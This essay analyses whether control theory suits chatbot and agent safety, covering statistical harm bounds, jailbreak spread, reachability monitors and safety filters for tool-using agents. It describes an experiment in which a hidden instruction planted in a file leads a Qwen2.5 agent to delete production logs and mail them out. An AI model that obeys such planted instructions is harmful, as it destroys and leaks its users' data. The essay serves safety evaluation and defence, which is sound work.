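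No bounded set contains every value that Gaussian noise can take. An engineer can still choose a range that the noise rarely leaves, such as −1 to 1 in the scalar example, and design for the worst disturbance within it. The guarantee then holds until the noise first leaves that range. At a standard deviation of 0.25, the chance of this happening within 10,000 steps is 0.47. An opponent who could choose a disturbance outside the range would do so at the first step.

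## Where the control analogy holds and where it misleads

A robot subject to unbounded noise can't be guaranteed to stay inside a bounded region. A chatbot that samples its tokens also has unbounded noise, so we can match the parts of the two systems to see how much of this result applies to chatbot failures.

| | Robot on a narrow path | Chatbot answering a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| State | Position and speed | All the text so far, including the prompt |
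| Controller | The program that picks motor commands | The trained model and its decoder, which pick the next token |
| Noise | Gusts, uneven ground, sensor errors | The random numbers the decoder adds to the logits |
| Safe set | Positions on the path | Texts that a judge would not label harmful |
| Horizon | Number of control steps | Tokens in an answer, times the number of answers |
| Starting state | Known to the engineer | Chosen by the user |

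Bhargava and colleagues list some differences that the table doesn't show. Text is discrete, and the state grows with every token. The user and the model take turns writing, whereas a motor command and a gust act on a robot at the same time. These differences complicate the mathematics, but the noise and the starting state matter more for safety.

### Where the match holds

Sampling at any temperature above 0 in effect adds unbounded noise to each logit. In the two-choice example, the model complies when the noise is large enough to reverse the gap between the two logits, much as a robot leaves the path when a gust pushes it past the edge.

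The proof that a robot must eventually leave a bounded safe set requires the chance of exit to stay above some positive minimum. A plain softmax sampler meets this condition because a model with a limited context length accepts only finitely many prompts, and each has a positive harm probability h (ignoring probabilities so small that the computer rounds them to zero). The smallest of these probabilities is the required minimum, so a user who keeps sending prompts forever will eventually get a harmful answer, whichever prompts they send, though the wait may be far too long to matter.

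Safety training acts like a controller that steers further from the edge. It can widen the gap and shrink h, but not to zero while the sampler is on. Extra distance also lowers the risk less than it does for a robot with Gaussian noise. In the scalar example, doubling the margin from four standard deviations to eight cuts the exit chance from about 6 in 100,000 to about 1 in 10^15. Doubling a logit gap from 7 to 14 at T = 1 cuts h from 1 in 1,100 to only 1 in 1.2 million, because the difference between two Gumbel draws has a fatter tail than a Gaussian. Matching the robot's 1 in 10^15 would take a gap of about 35 logits.

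In both cases, a guarantee has to be a probability over a limited number of draws. If an operator will accept a 1% chance of at least one harmful answer in a billion answers, the average probability of harm per answer can be at most about 1 in 100 billion, which is far too small to confirm by plain sampling.

### The operator owns the noise

A robot's designer can't stop the wind, but a chatbot's operator can set the temperature to 0. In the scalar example, this would be like setting the standard deviation of the noise to 0. The controller would move the state to the centre, where it would stay forever, so the impossibility result would no longer apply.

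Engineers can sometimes reduce the noise in a control system too. In the simulation of a four-legged robot by Cosner and colleagues, the disturbance represented the gap between a simplified model of the robot's motion and a full one, and a better model would narrow that gap. But no model of the robot can remove gusts of wind. In a language model, greedy decoding leaves only rounding differences, which the operator can also remove.

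The operator of a chatbot therefore chooses to risk unlucky draws by sampling, having decided that varied answers or better reasoning are worth it, while the robot designer has no such choice.

The analogy can also suggest the wrong remedy. An engineer who blamed noise for a chatbot's failures would lower the temperature. In the two-choice example, this reduces failures on the ordinary prompt but makes the adversarial prompt more likely to cause one.

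### Prompts come from people who learn

The bounds in control theory average over disturbances, such as gusts of wind hitting a robot. The average is informative because future disturbances will resemble past ones, and the next gust doesn't depend on whether the last one knocked the robot over. Prompts stop behaving this way once attackers reword them after each refusal and post the ones that work online for others to copy.

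Suppose a tester takes 3,000 random prompts from ordinary traffic, samples one answer to each, and finds no harm. If one prompt in 10,000 is a jailbreak that always works, and the other prompts never cause harm, the tester will get this result about 74% of the time. The average harm probability is 0.0001, but if the jailbreak then spreads to a tenth of the traffic, the average rises to 0.1, although the model hasn't changed.

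#### What 3,000 harmless answers prove

Drawing many answers to a single prompt gives a firmer guarantee. The earlier rule that n harmless answers put h below about 3/n comes from setting (1 − h)^n, the chance that all n are harmless, equal to 0.05. The exact solution is

h = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is 0.000998 for n = 3,000. A tester who finds no harm can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that h is below about 0.1%.

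The bound assumes that the judge detects every harmful answer. If the judge detects only half of them, the bound doubles to about 0.2%. The answers must also be independent, so 3,000 copies of one greedy answer count as a single observation. Under greedy decoding, though, a single answer determines h, apart from rounding.

The guarantee doesn't extend to any other prompt, even one that differs by a word. In an experiment by Angell and colleagues, paraphrasing one question raised the probability of a harmful answer by a factor of about 200,000. If a robot stays on its path in 3,000 runs, the result applies to the next run because the robot will start from about the same place in about the same wind, whereas a chatbot's next user may send any prompt.

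A tester can cover several prompts at once by dividing the 5% allowance for error among them. With 1,000 prompts, each gets 0.005% and needs about 9,900 draws, or 9.9 million in total. Covering all the possible ten-token prompts in Falcon's vocabulary, about 10^48, would raise the number of draws per prompt only to about 113,000, but there are far too many prompts to test.

#### Sampling the prompts as well

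Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, a toolkit from Apple, sample over user inputs instead of fixing one. They sort outputs into N categories, which could be as simple as safe and unsafe, and draw inputs at random from a distribution that the tester chooses. To see every category that comes up with probability at least p, with confidence 1 − δ, the tester needs m samples, where

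m ≥ max(N, ln(δ/N) / ln(1 − p))

With two categories, p = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, m is about 3,700. This is more than 3,000 because the formula splits the allowance for error between the categories.

Cheng and colleagues describe an output that never appears in the sample as unreachable with probability at least 1 − δ. Their theorem supports only the weaker conclusion that the output comes up less than a fraction p of the time for inputs from the chosen distribution. An attacker's prompt can easily make up a much smaller fraction of those inputs than p. They also warn that the guarantee doesn't transfer to a different distribution of inputs.

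#### No small set of prompts to defend against

Worst-case control doesn't require a probability distribution over disturbances, but it does require a known set of possible disturbances. In the example with disturbances between −D and D, the engineer only had to check the two extremes. For prompts, the equivalent of D would be the most, in logits, that any wording can narrow the gap between refusal and compliance. If someone proved that this was 10 logits, and training gave every plain request a gap of at least 12, the first token of a greedy answer would always be a refusal.

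Nobody has proved a useful limit of this kind for a full model. A search for attacks can only show that D is at least as large as the biggest shift it found. Limiting prompt length makes the set of possible prompts finite, but still far too large to check. Engineers also have no known way to order prompts so that the worst ones are at the extremes, so they can't check a few extremes and infer the rest.

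### Choosing the starting state

Under greedy decoding, the prompt fixes the whole answer. In control terms, the user picks the starting state and the system then runs by itself. The exit probability from a known start then matters less than whether any start available to the user leads to harm. Reachability analysis, the branch of control theory that deals with this question, works backwards from the set of failures to the states that lead there.

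Backward reachability analysis can find starts that are inside the safe set but later leave it. As a small example without noise, let x_{k+1} = 1.5·x_k, and let the safe set be |x| ≤ 1. A start of 0.3 is well inside the safe set, but the state reaches 1.01 after three steps. Every start with |x| above about 0.2 is outside the safe set at some point within four steps, counting the start itself, and these starts form the backward reachable tube for that horizon.

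Karnik and Bansal (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, apply this to language models. They begin with a system that has a state, a control input and a random disturbance. The prompt sets the initial state, and the assumption of greedy decoding removes the disturbance. They then define a score ℓ that is zero or negative for harmful text, and give each state the value

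V(z_t) = the lowest ℓ from step t to the end of the answer

If V is zero or negative, the answer will turn harmful at some point, even if the text so far looks harmless. A monitor can then stop the answer before the harmful part.

This would be a strong guarantee if V were exact, but a small neural network learns V from example answers. The state is the language model's internal representation of the latest token, which leaves out stored information about earlier tokens that the model also reads, so two texts with the same state could continue differently. The score ℓ comes from a classifier of offensive language trained on about 58 million tweets, so a politely worded bomb recipe might count as safe.

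On five open models, the monitor predicted unsafe answers more accurately than two earlier methods that also treat models as dynamical systems. But all three test sets are older than the monitor, so they contain no prompts written to fool it.

### The user as controller

Someone who picks the starting state and every later message has a good claim to be the controller, with the model as the system being steered. Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023), in *Taming AI Bots*, set up a conversation in this way. The state x(k) is the text in the model's context, u(k) is the user's message, and F is the trained model's response:

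x(k+1) = F(x(k), u(k)) + n(k)

The term n(k) is the sampling noise, which now hinders the attacker as wind hinders a robot's controller. This fits the two-choice example, where removing the noise makes the chosen prompt succeed every time.

Their analysis uses these definitions:

- The reachable set of a starting token contains every complete sentence that the model can generate from it.
- The θ-reachable set contains only the sentences that the model generates with probability at least θ.
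- A model is well-trained if, for some θ above 0, its θ-reachable set contains only meaningful sentences, which are those that someone could assemble from pieces of text on the internet.
- A model is controllable if every meaningful sentence has some starting input from which the model generates it with probability close to 1, in finitely many steps.

The usefulness of the control analogy depends mostly on the threshold θ. Soatto and colleagues note that at a high enough temperature the sampler could in principle generate any sequence of tokens from any start. Plain reachability is therefore almost useless as a safety concept, since it holds for every sentence. Controllability would worry a developer more, because it means a user can make a chosen output nearly certain.

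An attacker who can repeat requests needs a much lower success rate per try than that. If each independent try succeeds with probability θ = 0.05, the probability of at least one success in 60 tries is 0.95.

The definition of a well-trained model is too loose to support many conclusions. It requires likely sentences to be meaningful, but as written every model satisfies it, because θ can be set so high that no sentence counts as likely. It also allows a model to give meaningful sentences low probability.

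#### Are chatbots controllable?

Soatto and colleagues conclude that language models are controllable, but their proof relies on a demanding condition. If every token in the context except one is fixed, each choice of the remaining token must lead to a different next token, and every possible next token must result from some choice. Real models don't behave like this. After "two plus two equals", changing one earlier word will usually leave "four" as the most likely next token.

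To apply the theorem to chatbots, they group sentences into "meanings" with a trained classifier and postulate that the model's map between meanings is effectively one-to-one and covers every meaning. They call this postulate "the most fragile element of our analysis" and say that it cannot be tested with today's means. Bhargava and colleagues add that restricting the analysis to meaningful sentences makes it hard to apply, since it excludes unusual inputs and outputs. GCG often finds gibberish strings, which fall outside the theory.

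*GenCtrl* also treats the user as a controller, and its experiments showed control to be fragile. Cheng and colleagues asked three open models with 3 or 4 billion parameters for stories with a given level of formality between 0 and 1. After each attempt, they told the model the score it had reached and the score they wanted. Without worked examples, none of the models could cover the whole range within five turns. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B could, but SmolLM3-3B still couldn't. The models often overshot the target despite the feedback. The overall pattern was similar with greedy decoding and with sampling.

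This doesn't refute the claim that chatbots are controllable, because the messages followed fixed templates and nobody searched for better ones. It also gives little reassurance about attacks, because a model that can't hit a formality of 0.3 on request may still be easy to push into one harmful answer.

A user also steers without seeing the whole system. *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models* (2024) finds that when a provider adds a hidden system prompt, a user generally can't work out the model's state from its replies, because different states can produce the same text. This makes precise steering harder, though attacks such as Best-of-N have succeeded by observing only the replies.

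#### A second controller

The system's designer can also steer the conversation. Soatto and colleagues model this with a second input v(k), such as a hidden reminder to "be nice", so that the response becomes F(x(k), u(k), v(k)). The user tries to reach a toxic state in as few turns as possible, and the designer tries to delay this while changing harmless conversations as little as possible.

They don't expect anyone to solve this contest exactly for current models. Their formula also seems not to do what they intended, because it multiplies the size of each change by e^φ − 1. Since φ is about 0 for harmless text, changes to harmless conversations count for almost nothing.

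### Agents face outside disturbances again

Agents are models that use tools, such as a browser or a file system, and act on the results. The operator can make the model's choices deterministic, but a web page may still fail to load, a tool may malfunction, and an attacker may plant an instruction in a document. Like wind in a control problem, these disturbances come from outside the controller.

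Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, treat the language model as the controller and the software around it as the system it controls. They built a simulated file system in which tool calls misfire with probability 0.12. In 39 of 150 runs, the first file contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and mail them out. A 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 caused harm in 20.7% of runs at temperature 0 and 21.3% at temperature 1, a difference of one run. The model never caused harm unless attacked, and at temperature 0 the attack succeeded in 31 of the 39 runs.

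Their defence is a filter that blocks certain tool calls. It reduces the transcript to a few true-or-false facts, such as whether the agent has permission to write files. For each combination s of these facts, the filter has a list of permitted calls, which always includes stopping and handing over to a person. The risk of harm within k more calls is

V_k(s) = the largest value, over permitted calls a, of Σ P(s' | s, a) · V_{k−1}(s')

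where P(s' | s, a) is the probability that call a leads from s to s', and V is 1 once harm has happened. Taking the largest value means assuming that the model always makes the worst permitted call. The result therefore covers a model that has fallen for a planted instruction, and it still holds if the operator swaps in a different model. Probability enters only through the software's responses.

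This approach treats the model as worst-case and the tools as probabilistic, over a limited number of calls. The probabilities are estimated from logs, and the filter assumes the most dangerous values within a margin of those estimates. The margin can be wide. If a single kind of call has two possible outcomes, one of them harmful, and 10,000 logged calls were all harmless, the paper's formula allows, with 95% confidence, a harm probability of up to 0.0136 per call, or about 0.13 over ten calls. The calculation used above for a single prompt would give 0.0003 per call.

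With the filter on, none of the seven controllers tested caused harm in 150 runs each. By the same reasoning as for the 3,000 answers, this puts each controller's failure rate below 2% with 95% confidence. The 7-billion-parameter model completed its task 55.3% of the time with or without the filter. The filter raised a smaller version's completion rate from 3.3% to 38.7%, because when it blocked a premature call, the model went back for the confirmation it had skipped.

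Another version of the filter, tested for comparison, took the estimated probabilities at face value. The logs came from a careful agent that never went near the hazards, so this version certified zero risk and blocked nothing. An adversarial controller then caused harm in every test. Logs of good behaviour can mislead in the same way as a sample of ordinary prompts.

The certificate depends on the chosen facts capturing everything relevant to what happens next. Baheri and Wei can test this on logs, but passing the test doesn't prove the facts are sufficient. The engineer must also be able to list the possible outcomes of each call and recognise harm when it happens. Both are much easier when the outcome is deleted production logs than when it is a paragraph of chemistry.

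### The case for keeping the analogy

The control analogy holds best when the harm occurs outside the text. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, define failure by outcomes such as a car crash or an empty bank account, and measure how far the current state is from failure. They call a state safe if some sequence of actions can avoid failure from then on. Their safety filter checks each action the model proposes and replaces any that look unsafe with actions from a fallback policy.

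Most chatbot safeguards ignore the fact that refusing can be dangerous. If a model that is driving a car towards an obstacle refuses to act, the car crashes. Training filters on outcomes addresses this problem. In simulated driving, online shopping and driver assistance, Pandya and colleagues found that these filters detected danger more accurately than filters trained on labelled text, without harming task performance.

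Their filter gives a weaker guarantee than its definitions suggest, because the value of a state depends on the average value of the states that may follow. If the next state has value 1 with probability 0.9 and −1 with probability 0.1, the average is 0.8, which counts as safe even though one attempt in ten fails. Bounds like those of Cosner and colleagues would make that risk explicit, which is a reason to borrow more from control theory.

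The control analogy is useful for chatbots. Under it, an operator who samples must state a horizon, set a risk budget and acknowledge that the risk isn't zero. Its equation also has separate terms for random noise and for inputs chosen by an opponent, and the two require different methods.

### The case for dropping it

For chatbots, though, the useful part of that accounting is the formula 1 − (1 − h)^k, which needs no control theory. A barrier function needs a measurable distance to the edge of the safe set, and nobody has a reliable way to measure that distance for the meaning of a text. Worst-case control needs a known limit on the disturbance, and prompts have no useful limit.

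The impossibility theorem also draws attention to the less serious failure, the one caused by sampling randomness. An operator can avoid that failure by changing one setting, but many of the prompts that attackers have already found will still work.

Guarantees borrowed from control engineering can also mislead buyers. A company could truthfully advertise a harm probability below 0.1% with 95% confidence after testing one prompt 3,000 times, or after sampling thousands of ordinary prompts. A customer who knows how engineers certify aircraft might assume that the figure covers hostile conditions. Computer security is a better model for hostile inputs because it assumes an attacker who studies the system before choosing an input.

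The analogy seems worth keeping for an agent with a short list of irreversible actions, but not for a chatbot whose only output is text. An agent that can also write freely combines the two cases. For example, a filter can limit when it sends an email, but the wording of the email is as hard to certify as any chatbot's answer.
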